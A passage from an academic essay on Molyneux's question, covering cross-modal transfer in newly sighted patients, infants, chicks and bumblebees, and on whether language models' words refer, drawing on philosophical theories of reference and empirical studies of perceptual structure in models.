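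Research on the size-weight illusion suggests a similar timetable. Most people who lift two objects of equal weight feel that the smaller one is heavier. Pant, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021), in *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired…*, asked people to rate cubes in three sizes that weighed either 350 g or 700 g. The illusion was as strong in people who had been born with dense cataracts as in sighted people. This was also true when participants lifted the cubes by a ribbon and so could judge size only by eye. However, everyone in the cataract group had been able to see for more than six months, so the results don't show that the illusion needs no visual experience.

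*Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion* (Piller, Senna and Ernst, 2023) therefore included people with less experience of seeing. Of those tested within six months of surgery, 60% judged the smaller object to be heavier, which did not differ significantly from chance. Of those tested later, 91% did. When participants decided which of two shapes was called "Bouba" and which "Kiki", 58% gave the usual answer, that the round shape is Bouba, in the first six months, and 91% did later. Visual acuity hardly changed over a similar period in 27 patients measured twice, so sharper eyesight is probably not the explanation. But the early groups were small, so the tests could have missed a weak illusion, just as Held's test, with a result of 58%, could have missed weak transfer.

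Children's use of shape can also improve before their visual acuity does. In *Form Perception as a Bridge to Real-World Functional Proficiency*, Ben-Ami, Shukla and colleagues found this in 23 children in India who fitted shapes into matching holes in a board before and after cataract surgery. The children used their eyes and hands together, so practice at linking the two may have contributed.

People may be able to link touch to visual space without doing so automatically. When sighted people cross their hands, they get worse at judging which hand felt a tap first, because they automatically locate the taps in the space around them as well as on their skin. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* compares this effect when people feel only taps and when sounds are mixed in, which makes location in outside space matter. It concludes that the automatic habit depends on vision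 early in life, but the ability does not. If shape works in the same way, a newly sighted patient might be able to link felt and seen shape but not do so unless the task prompts her to.

### Newborns, chicks and bumblebees

Newborn babies have had little time to learn how the things they feel look, and their eyes are undamaged. In 1979 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton gave 32 babies, about a month old, either a smooth or a knobbly dummy to suck for 90 seconds without seeing it. They then showed the babies both kinds. The babies spent 71.8% of their looking time on the kind they had sucked, and 67.1% in a second experiment with another 32 babies.

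Daphne Maurer and colleagues could not reproduce this in 1999. They controlled for babies' tendency to look to one side and for any preference for one of the objects. Their first experiment, with 48 babies, produced an effect only on the first trial in one group, and the effect disappeared in a new group of 16. They then repeated the original procedure exactly with 32 babies and again found no transfer.

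Arlette Streri and Edouard Gentaz had more success in 2003, when they tested babies' hands instead of their mouths. Twelve newborns, on average less than three days old, held an object they could not see. They later looked longer at a new object than at the one they had held, while twelve others who had held nothing looked equally at both. But Meltzoff and Borton's babies had looked longer at the familiar object. Either preference would show that the babies could tell the difference, but a researcher who accepts either has two chances of finding an effect, so the evidence would be stronger if researchers stated in advance which one they expected. Elisabetta Versace, who studies newborn animals, points out in The Conversation that nobody can be sure what babies have already experienced by the time of the test.

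Researchers can control that experience in chicks. Chicks hatch with well-developed senses and can walk almost at once, and a short time in the dark does not harm their sight. For *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (2024), Versace, Freeland and Emmerson hatched chicks in complete darkness beside wooden cubes. Some chicks had smooth cubes, and others had cubes with twelve metal bolts sticking out of the sides. Other chicks, recorded in infrared under the same conditions, spent more than half their time touching the cubes. Young chicks tend to become attached to whatever they first meet, so the researchers expected the chicks to approach the kind of cube they had touched.

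After at least 24 hours, each chick saw light for the first time, in an arena with one cube of each kind behind mesh. The team tested 103 chicks, and 72 approached a cube within six minutes. Of the time they spent near either cube, chicks raised with smooth cubes spent 61% near the smooth one, compared with 45% for chicks raised with bumpy cubes (p = 0.004). The difference was already significant in the first minute. The team had placed a box of visible bolts behind the smooth cube so that the chicks could not choose a side by how much metal it had.

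This is the best evidence so far that transfer can happen without any joint experience of sight and touch, but it is less clear what transferred. Both objects were cubes, so the chicks did not have to tell one overall shape from another, as Molyneux's man did. They might have matched bumpiness or the number of things sticking out. The effect was also modest. Chicks raised with bumpy cubes spent 55% of their time near the bumpy one, which on its own is close to chance, and the conclusion rests on the difference between the two groups. A bird that has to walk and feed soon after hatching may also have inborn links between sight and touch that a human baby lacks.

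Lars Chittka and colleagues gave bumblebees a choice between cubes and spheres, which is closer to the one Molyneux described. As Scientific American's *Bumblebees Solve a 17th-Century Psychological Puzzle* describes, one group learned in the light which shape came with sugar, with the objects in closed dishes so that the bees could see but not touch them. In the dark, these bees then spent longer in contact with the rewarded shape. Another group learned by touch in the dark and recognised the shape by sight in the light. The zoologist Ludwig Huber objected that the bees could have transferred a single feature, such as having sharp edges, without representing the whole object. The philosopher Jonathan Birch noted that they might have learned in the nest how edges and curves look and feel. Birch's objection doesn't apply to chicks hatched in the dark, but Huber's still does.

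### Designing a better transfer test

If a subject fails, the tester has to know that the subject could do the task by touch alone and by sight alone. A clear success already shows that both senses worked well enough, so the tester instead needs to know whether the subject had already experienced the two senses together, and which feature the subject used. The Ethiopian study's lack of single-sense controls therefore matters far more for the boy who got 6 out of 10 than for the two who got 9.

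The within-vision control should also require the same kind of seeing as the transfer task. In Held's experiment, the tester could have turned the sample between the two viewings, or changed its colour or the lighting. A patient who matched by shadow or outline would then do badly on the control, and the tester would know not to attribute a poor transfer score to the link between the senses. If the visual objects are flat, the tester also needs to check that the subject can match flat shapes by touch.

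The tester can vary the wrong option to find out which feature a successful subject used. Suppose the sample is a block with four studs. In some trials the other block has eight studs, and in others it has four in a different arrangement. A subject who counts studs will do well in the first kind of trial but perform at chance in the second. Clarke's speed test can also help, since counting should take longer when there are more studs. The tester should start with easy pairs, because a subject who fails only on hard ones may have partial transfer.

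To have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 65% in one subject, a tester needs about 90 trials for each kind of wrong option. That is a lot to ask of a child two days after eye surgery, and every trial in which she both sees and handles an object gives her a chance to learn how its look and feel go together. Giving no feedback and never letting her both see and feel the same object would reduce that risk.

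Held and colleagues asked whether people must see and touch things at the same time to link the two senses, and none of the later patient studies settles this. Patients may improve because they see objects while handling them, or because separate practice at seeing and feeling is enough. A tester could compare subjects who see and handle the same objects with subjects who see one set and handle another, giving both groups equal practice in each sense. Nobody could impose these conditions on a newly sighted child, who handles whatever is in front of her, but the experiment should be feasible with chicks and with a model whose training data the experimenter chooses.

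## What makes a word refer to an object, and could a model's words do so?

After the operation that gave him sight, Cheselden's patient could not tell objects apart by looking at them, but he could still refer to them with words he had used for years. Recognising an object is therefore different from referring to it, and a model might be able to do either without the other.

An older theory held that a word refers to whatever fits the description in the speaker's mind. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers that this is wrong for names and for words such as "water". They thought a word's reference depends largely on its history. Other philosophers think it depends instead on the speaker's perceptual contact with the object, or on the function a mental state has acquired through evolution or learning.

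### Words with the right history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply the historical theory to models trained only on text. They imagine Luke, a logic student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. Luke repeats the claim in a text message. His message is false because Peano did not prove this. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted Luke's description, the message would be a true statement about Gödel, since Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel. By contrast, ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would not have stated anything.

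Luke is connected to Peano by a chain of speakers. In Kripke's simplified picture, someone gives a thing its name in a sort of baptism, other people learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches Luke. Luke can then use the name to refer to Peano without having any true beliefs about him. This is a form of externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

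Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people used it for. Putnam also pointed out that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them calls an elm a beech, they are wrong, because ordinary speakers defer to those who know trees.

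A common argument that language models' words do not refer is that the models receive only strings of symbols, and the form of a string does not determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings came from people who were using them to refer. If a model trained on Luke's sentence outputs "Peano", its word may trace back to Peano just as Luke's does. They compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to exchange sensible messages, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano.

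Mandelkern and Linzen draw a cautious conclusion about the model's words and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. The conclusion depends on whether models belong to our speech community in the way that keeps the chain of use between word and object unbroken. Membership might require drawing the usual inferences, for example from "elm" to "tree", but models are good at connecting words with other words. It might also require an intention to use the word as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen note that young children refer successfully without being able to describe any such intention, so the requirement cannot be very demanding. They leave open whether a model could meet it.

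*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that models lack the intentions that would give their words meaning. Many expressions have several possible meanings, and the speaker's intention settles which one is correct. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss one such case, "Kim won't eat the kiwi", and answer that we can tell from the surrounding words, or from the numbers inside the model, whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. This explains how we could find out which meaning is correct. But their opponents want to know what makes that meaning correct, and evidence that helps a reader guess the meaning does not obviously make it correct.

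A model's outputs are poor evidence about the history of its words. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, ask about a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. We can extend their case by supposing that the trails match an ordinary model's training text letter for letter, and that both training runs start from the same random numbers. The two models would be identical and get the same result on every test, yet on the historical theory only the one trained on ordinary text could have words that refer. To learn that history, we have to look at where the training text came from, and we know that people wrote most of the text used to train real models.

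Deference is easier to test. If a model calls an elm a beech, a tester could tell it how botanists use the two words. A speaker who defers to botanists would then withdraw the statement as false, rather than insist on a private meaning for "beech". A sceptic could still object that the model was only reproducing how people respond to correction.

### The oxygen in the water

On Kripke's account, a name is passed along a chain of speakers, and each person who picks it up must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that the quick argument that models' words refer drops this requirement and keeps only the causal links. Ostertag calls the resulting view naive externalism and argues that it fails even for human speakers.

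The argument concerns what counts as an explanation. When we ask why something happened, we usually mean why it happened rather than something else, and a good answer has to cite a difference between the two. Ostertag's example is paresis, a disease that develops only from untreated syphilis, and in only about one case in ten. If John has paresis and José and Maryan do not, the fact that only John had untreated syphilis helps explain the difference, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis.

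The history of how people used the word "water" can explain why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since only H₂O was present when they used it. But oxygen was also present whenever people pointed at water. If that history contains only causal links, both substances have the same links to the word, so the history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

A naive externalist might appeal to experts to explain the difference, since chemists apply the word "water" to pure samples of H₂O and not to pure oxygen. Ostertag replies that chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, which is not pure, and that what they accept as water in the laboratory varies with the experiment. To say which of these uses count, the naive externalist would have to bring back the beliefs and abilities that the theory was meant to avoid.

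The word "cube" raises the same difficulty. Everything people have correctly called a cube was also a solid with corners. In the invented training pictures, every cube was red and every sphere was blue, so the word "cube" had as strong a causal link to red things as to cubes.

This is a good objection to the claim that causal history alone fixes reference, but I think it does less damage to the claim about models. "Water" came to refer to the liquid rather than the oxygen, by whatever means, long before anyone trained a model. Luke does not have to settle this again, because he borrows the word from people who already use it for the liquid, and perhaps a model can borrow it too. Kripke's condition is the more pressing problem for models, because it applies to the borrower. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference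 did not need deference, but doubts that either is true.

### Do words refer, or only speakers?

Baggio and Murphy think the historical theory suits only a narrow class of words. "Peano" and "water" fit it well, because the chain can lead back to a man or a liquid. It is harder to say what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to. Words like "here" and "now" depend on where and when the speaker is, and it is unclear where a language model is.

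Their deeper objection is that only people refer, not words. People do so by using words with intentions and with a mental model of the world, as the British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1950. Luke's message and the ants' trail have the same letters, but on this view they seem different because we suppose that Luke meant something.

Baggio and Murphy recognize a problem with this. If a model's "Peano" referred to nobody, its statement that Peano taught in Bologna would not be false about him, and it would be hard to say what we are doing when we check a model's summaries for mistakes. They suggest that a model's output can be about Peano, or about electrons, even if the model cannot refer to them. But it is unclear how much this differs from the view of Mandelkern and Linzen, who also did not claim that the model itself refers. If a sentence is about Peano, and what he did makes it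 false, then his name already functions much as a referring name would.

"Cube" has a definition that anyone can learn, and it is neither a name nor a word for a natural substance. Its history may therefore matter less than that of "water", but deference to other speakers still matters, since someone who calls every box a cube is wrong about shoeboxes. Something else must determine what "that cube" refers to, because the word's history can't distinguish one cube from all the others.

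### Which of two identical cubes?

Suppose two identical red cubes are on a table, and a woman looks at one of them and says "that cube is mine". She has one particular cube in mind, but the description "the red cube with 5 cm sides" fits both. A more detailed description of its appearance would also fit both, because the cubes look the same.

She could say "the cube on the left", but this works only from her side of the table. To use the description, she already has to know where the cubes are in relation to her, which she knows by looking. The description can also fit a different cube from the one she is thinking about. If someone slowly swaps the cubes while she watches, "the cube on the left" will fit the other one, while "that cube" still refers to the one she has been following.

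Evans, whose square-of-lights example appeared earlier, thought that a person cannot think about an object without knowing which object it is. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) he argued that perception can supply this knowledge when it keeps the person informed about the object and lets her locate it in the space around her. He thought a past causal link was not enough, and imagined someone who once saw two indistinguishable steel balls circling the same point and now remembers nothing that is true of only one of them. He concluded that she cannot think about one ball in particular, even though both affected her eyes.

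Evans had also found a problem for simple causal-chain theories of reference. "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland until Marco Polo, misled by hearsay, applied it to the island. The chain leads back to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island. Evans proposed that reference depends on which thing is the main source of the speakers' information.

Campbell, in *Reference and Consciousness* (2002), gives the central role to conscious attention. Attending to one cube selects it for further processing, so the brain can combine its colour, shape and position. Campbell holds that the attention must be conscious. People with blindsight, a result of brain damage, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can guess better than chance about things there. On Campbell's view, such a person would not understand "that cube" as applied to a cube in the blind area, however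 accurate their guesses were.

Imogen Dickie's *Fixing Reference* (2015) connects reference with justification. Roughly, a set of beliefs is about an object if, given how the person forms them, they would be false of that object only by bad luck and true of it not merely by good luck. The woman forms her beliefs about where her cube is by watching it, so if they are also true of the other cube, that is a coincidence.

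A tester could look for this kind of tracking with a video of two identical cubes. One cube flashes in the first frame, then both move and cross paths several times, and the tester asks where the cube that flashed ended up. To remove shortcuts, the tester makes pairs of videos with the same first and last frames but different movements, so that the right answer is "left" in one and "right" in the other. People are good at tasks like this. In 1988, Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm found that people could follow about four moving items among others that looked the same.

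A model that passed would have followed one cube rather than a description of it. Evans would also ask whether the model could direct an action at the cube. Campbell's condition cannot be checked, because there is no agreed test for whether a model's attention is conscious.

A photograph gives a model less contact with objects than a video does. The visual tokens carry some information about position, so a model can distinguish the left cube from the right one, and both cubes caused the pixels. But if someone swaps the real cubes after taking the photograph, nothing in the model changes. The model's phrase "that cube" can refer at most to the cube that was on the left at the time of the photograph.

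### A cow on a dark night

A theory that ties a word's meaning to whatever causes people to say it has trouble explaining how anyone could misapply the word. Suppose a man sees a cow on a dark night and says "horse". We want to say that he is wrong. But if both horses and cows on dark nights cause him to say "horse", then under this theory the word may mean "horse or cow on a dark night", in which case he is right.

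The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. In Dretske's strict sense, a state carries the information that a horse is present only if the state guarantees a horse. Suppose the state behind the man's word has occurred 1,000 times, 980 times because of a horse and 20 times because of a dark cow. Then

P(horse | state) = 0.98

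P(horse or dark cow | state) = 1

The state correlates better with "horse or cow on a dark night" than with "horse". Whatever the mistakes are, we can always improve the correlation by adding their causes to the description. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

Dretske later explained representation in terms of function, as did Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helps explain why animals still have hearts. In the same way, a state represents what its function is to track. It can track badly and still have that function, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

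Training gives a model's internal states a history that we can use in calculations. Suppose a model has to name the animal in photographs of horses and cows. Without a particular internal state, it would give "horse" and "cow" a probability of 0.5 each, so the correct word's surprisal would be 1 bit. When the state is active, the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.95 and "cow" 0.05.

| What activates the state | Number of photographs | Change in surprisal per photograph | Total change |
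| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A horse, captioned "horse" | 980 | −0.926 bits | −907 bits |
| A dark cow, captioned "cow" | 20 | +3.322 bits | +66 bits |

Training lowers surprisal, so it keeps the state because responding to horses improves the model's predictions, even though responding to dark cows makes them worse. On the functional theory, the state's function is to track horses, and its response to a dark cow is an error. "Horse or dark cow" fits the activations better, but it does not explain why training kept the state.

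The answer would change if the caption writers had also mistaken the dark cows for horses. Each dark cow would lower the surprisal by 0.926 bits, just as a horse does, and training would have kept the state partly because of the dark cows. The state's function might then be to track either horses and dark cows or whatever people caption "horse".

If the training pictures had included no dark cows, the calculation would not settle the matter. Dretske once proposed that only the situations in which a learner acquires a state determine what it represents, so calling a dark cow "horse" later would be an error. Jerry Fodor replied that a dark cow would also have caused "horse" during learning if one had turned up. He suggested instead that dark cows cause "horse" only because horses do, while horses would cause it even if dark cows did not. A tester could retrain a model to stop using "horse"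 for horses in daylight and check whether it also stopped using the word for dark cows. But it might do so simply because horses and dark cows both activate a detector for large four-legged outlines.

Functional theorists also disagree about what a signal represents when two features occur together. Frogs and toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their surroundings are mostly food. Millikan holds that the signal triggering the snap represents food, because snapping benefits the animal only if it catches food. Karen Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the signal responds to. The same disagreement arises for the model that names cubes by colour. On Neander's approach, its internal state represents red, whereas on Millikan's it may represent cubes, since the word is right only if there is a cube. Repainting the cubes would not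 settle the disagreement, because it would show only that the state responds to colour, which both sides already accept.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use the functional theory to argue that some language models' words already refer. Their title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to systems that work with vectors, meaning lists of numbers. They find five things that researchers call grounding:

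- connecting a representation to what it stands for in the world
- connecting it to representations of sensation and movement
- connecting it to other words
- reaching a shared understanding in conversation
- connecting it to stored facts, as in a database

They argue that only the connection to the world addresses Harnad's puzzle, because the others connect one representation to another. This also counts against Harnad's own solution. If "horse" is connected to a detector in the mind, we still have to explain why the detector's output is about horses.

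Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain. It must also have persisted through evolution, learning or training because it carried that information. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges are a simple case. Their activity carries information about edges, the brain uses that information, and this helps explain why the cells evolved. In Kanizsa's triangle, an illusion, the cells respond where there is no edge, and so they misrepresent what is there.

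They think that language models meet the first condition easily, because people who live in the world wrote their training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because other people have told us about it. The second condition is harder to meet, because a model can predict the next word correctly whether or not the resulting sentence is true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training, in which people compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one. This training makes the preferred answers more probable, so internal states that help the model get facts right are kept because of how things are in the world. The model can still make mistakes, since a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may be enough in a few narrow domains, such as lists of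 moves in the board game Othello, where a model developed internal states that track the board.

An important objection is that people reward the answers they believe, which are not always true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that states in a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs. If raters believe that red enrages bulls, training favours states that match their mistake, as with the miscaptioned cows.

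Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that many human beliefs are true, and that people often hold them because of how the world is, so facts about the world still help explain why a state survived. That seems right when the raters are well informed, but it leaves open whether the state's function is to match the facts or the raters' beliefs. Experimenters could separate the two by using raters with known misconceptions. The problem is also smaller when no person judges success, as when a robot either picks up the cube or drops it.

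Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. It is not sufficient because a model that receives pixels may still represent only patterns of pixels. They imagine implants, called sensorigraphs, that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth. A model trained to predict these recordings would have extremely rich connections between words and sensations. But it would still be learning to continue a record of other people's contact with the world, so they conclude that rich sensory data does not guarantee reference.

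The conclusion applies to many real models. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA partly on text that GPT-4 had written without seeing the pictures. If an internal state helped LLaVA reproduce this text, training kept it because it matched what GPT-4 wrote, including any mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects images and words with actions. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act. A language model attached to a robot would not gain such states if a separate program controlled the robot.

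Coelho Mollo and Millière treat theories of representation as scientific explanations, so they consider the traditional worries about whether a state has one definite content misguided. Mace (2025), in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, notes that some other recent theorists are also pragmatic about what a state represents but treat the pattern of brain activity that does the representing as real. Mace objects that it is unclear what measure researchers use to identify the same pattern in different systems. Someone testing whether a model can recognise cubes cannot avoid at least one question about content, namely whether the state tracks shape or colour. This is easier to answer than the question about water and oxygen, because a tester can change a cube's colour and still have a cube, but cannot take the oxygen out of water and still have water.

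### Is perception anything more than correlation?

Human vision depends on correlations too. A disc usually looks like a bump if it is brighter at the top and like a dent if it is brighter at the bottom, because light usually comes from above. Held's patients improved at matching felt shapes to seen ones within days, which suggests that people may also partly learn the link between touch and sight. One could therefore object that there is no contrast between perceiving a cube and tracking correlations. If people's words refer, then learning from correlations doesn't show that a model's words fail to refer.

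This objection is right about learning from correlations, but correlations differ in what they connect and when they break down. In text, the word "cube" correlates with the word "dice" whether or not a cube is present. When a person looks at a cube, her visual state depends on that cube and changes if someone replaces it with a ball. A model that receives a photograph depends in a similar way on what was in front of the camera, but only if it uses the photograph instead of relying on the text prior.

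For the red cubes and blue spheres, a tester can put a number on how much each feature matters. For shape, with the colour held fixed, it is:

effect of shape = P("cube" | do(shape = cube), colour) − P("cube" | do(shape = sphere), colour)

Here "do" means that the tester sets the shape rather than waiting for it to occur. The tester measures the effect of changing the shape for each colour and averages the results, then measures the effect of changing blue to red in the same way.

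| Model | Correlation of its answer with shape in training | Effect of shape | Effect of colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses shape | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Text prior only | None, as the answer never varies | 0 | 0 |

The objection still leaves a distinction between correlations that hold because of what makes something a cube and those that hold only because of how someone collected the pictures. People also take shortcuts, and may recognise a cow partly by the field it stands in, so the distinction does not separate people from machines. A real model could also have a sizeable effect in both columns.

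Changing the viewpoint helps show whether the state tracks cubes or only cube-like patterns of pixels. A cube seen face on, from one corner or in silhouette gives patterns with little in common, and the simplest description of what they share may be that a cube produced them. Dretske made a similar argument about animals that can detect a thing through many different cues. A drawing of a cube might also activate the state, but this need not be a mistake, because caption writers call drawings of cubes "cubes" too.

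People can also discover their errors by acting. Someone who mistakes a painted hexagon for a cube can walk around it or reach for it and discover that it is flat. A model that receives one photograph cannot check in this way, though a robot with a camera might. This matters for the functional theory because a system that learns from such discoveries has a standard of correctness that does not depend on captions.

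### Which theories could an experiment decide between?

Many of these theories predict the same behaviour from a given model but differ on whether that behaviour is enough for reference. An experiment can show which of the proposed conditions for reference a model meets, but often not which conditions are correct.

The clearest example is a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson in 1987, in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact copy of a man. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* explains that this is a problem for theories that base function on natural selection, if we think the copy's thoughts are as meaningful as the man's. The post suggests that the copy's thoughts could still have meaning, because we could best understand them as optimised to match the world. The equivalent for models would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's parameters.

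| Disagreement | Possible test on a model | What the test could decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a word's history is enough for reference, or perception is needed too | Compare a text-only model with one that also receives pictures | What pictures add to performance, but not whether the text-only model's words refer |
| Whether borrowing a word requires deference | Tell the model that experts use "beech" differently | Whether the model behaves like a deferring speaker, but not whether deference is required |
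| Whether the model's "that cube" depends on a description or on tracking | Swap two identical cubes in a video | Which of the two the model relies on |
| Whether attention must be conscious to fix reference | No agreed test | Nothing at present |
| Whether a state's job is to track cubes or what people call "cubes" | Train on captions with known, consistent errors, then test on new pictures | Whether the state follows the objects or the errors |
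| Whether a state represents what it responds to or what the system needs | Repaint the cubes | Which feature the state responds to, on which both sides agree |
| Whether meaning requires a history of selection | Compare a trained model with a chance copy | Nothing, because the two would behave identically |

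## How much can a model learn about the look of things from text alone?

A model trained only on text can output that ripe bananas are yellow, because people have often written it. Before crediting a multimodal model with perception, a tester needs to know how much it could have learned from text alone about how things look.

### What people born blind know about colour

People who have never seen colour learn about it mostly through language. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her team found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). This contradicts what Bedny describes as a common intuition, going back to Locke, that a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

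*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, adds that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. Language can even pass on odd associations. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early in life also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

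*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarises earlier studies that found gaps in this knowledge. In one, blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In another, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Blind participants seem to have learned broad distinctions from language more reliably than fine ones.

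### Comparing two patterns of similarity

In 2021 researchers looked for the same kind of colour knowledge in language models. The obstacle is that a model represents the word "red" as a long list of numbers, while a colour needs only three, for its lightness and its positions between red and green and between blue and yellow. The two lists have nothing in common to compare directly. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, got round this by comparing the relations within each set:

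1. They took 18 common colour terms and found the average position of each in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people.
2. For each of the 153 pairs of terms, they measured how strongly the model's two lists of numbers correlated.
3. For the same pairs, they turned the distance in colour space into a similarity, exp(−0.001 × distance²). Colours 10 units apart get a similarity of 0.90, and colours 50 units apart get 0.08.
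4. They checked whether the two sets of 153 similarities put the pairs in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of comparisons on which the two orders agree minus the share on which they disagree.
5. They shuffled the colours among the terms and repeated the calculation, to see what chance alone would produce.

The language model BERT reached a τ of 0.26 at its best layer when the colour terms appeared in sentences from the web. Ignoring ties, this means the two orders agreed on 63% of comparisons. Simple counts of which words appear near each other reached 0.17. Both scores were significant, and shuffling the colours removed the effect. However, the agreement was coarse. In both spaces, violet was close to purple and lavender and far from olive and black, but the order within such clusters did not consistently match.

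### Turning the compass

Knowing how words relate to each other is different from knowing which thing each word refers to. Patel and Pavlick (2022) separated the two in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, using GPT-3, which had been trained only on text. They gave it small worlds written in characters, such as a grid of zeros with a single 1 in the top right corner and the label "northeast". They represented each colour by the three numbers computers use to store it. They included examples for some words in the prompt, such as "north" and "east", and then tested the model on others, such as "south" and "west".

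GPT-3 could have memorised the right answers from web pages, so the researchers also rotated the worlds. After a quarter turn, the examples might label east as "north". A person who accepted that label would infer that west was "south", and a model that relied on the relations between directions should do the same. In a third version, the researchers assigned the labels at random, which destroyed those relations.

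| Words tested | True labels | Rotated labels | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions such as "left" and "top" | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

For positions, Patel and Pavlick swapped the labels in pairs instead of rotating them. The scores are low, even with lenient marking that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". Four smaller models mostly did no better than guessing among the relevant words. But GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated labels as with true ones. It had learned from text how the words relate to one another, and the examples in the prompt linked those words to the world.

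### Do vision and language models converge?

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) went beyond small domains like colours and compass points, testing thousands of everyday concepts with 14 vision models and 14 language models. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's output vectors over many pictures, and a language model's vectors for the word over many Wikipedia sentences. They used 70% of the concepts to find the rotation that best mapped the picture vectors onto the word vectors, then tested it on the rest.

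Each rotated picture list could land near any of 79,059 names. With the best pairs of models, a correct name was among the nearest 100 for about 64% of concepts, compared with 0.15% for random guessing. Larger language models did better than smaller ones. Li and colleagues argued that the models had learned from separate data, so any similarity must come from the world that both kinds of data describe.

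Another possible source is the people who made the data. The vision models that matched language best were trained to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen and named. Of the three families, the one trained without such labels, by filling in missing parts of pictures, matched it least well.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) generalizes findings like these, proposing that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, with pictures and text as two kinds of shadow.

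Their main measure counts shared neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, a vision model picks out the 10 most similar other pictures, and a language model picks out the 10 captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the average share of items on both lists:

score = average over all i of |N(picture i) ∩ N(caption i)| / 10

Here N is the set of 10 nearest neighbours. More capable language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

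They also explained why convergence might happen. Imagine a world of separate events, in which every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and neither loses any information. Two pictures then occur close together exactly as often as the two events do, and so do the two sentences. Some kinds of training push the similarity of two items towards their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of co-occurrence described earlier. If f is the vision model, g the language model and c₁ and c₂ are constants, then

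f(picture a) · f(picture b) − c₁ = PMI(event a, event b) = g(sentence a) · g(sentence b) − c₂

The two models would therefore end up with the same pattern of similarities without sharing data. This was checked with two layouts of colours, one built from how often colours appear near each other in photographs and the other from language models. Both roughly resembled the layout of human colour perception.

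Real captions do not meet the condition, since many pictures fit the caption "a dog on a beach". Huh and colleagues accepted this, and found that longer captions brought the models closer together. They still concluded that language models should achieve "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without any paired pictures. They also applied the argument to Molyneux's question, and expected that the newly sighted man would fail at first but, after some experience of seeing, could easily map what he saw onto the shapes he knew by touch.

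### Asking a text model to "see"

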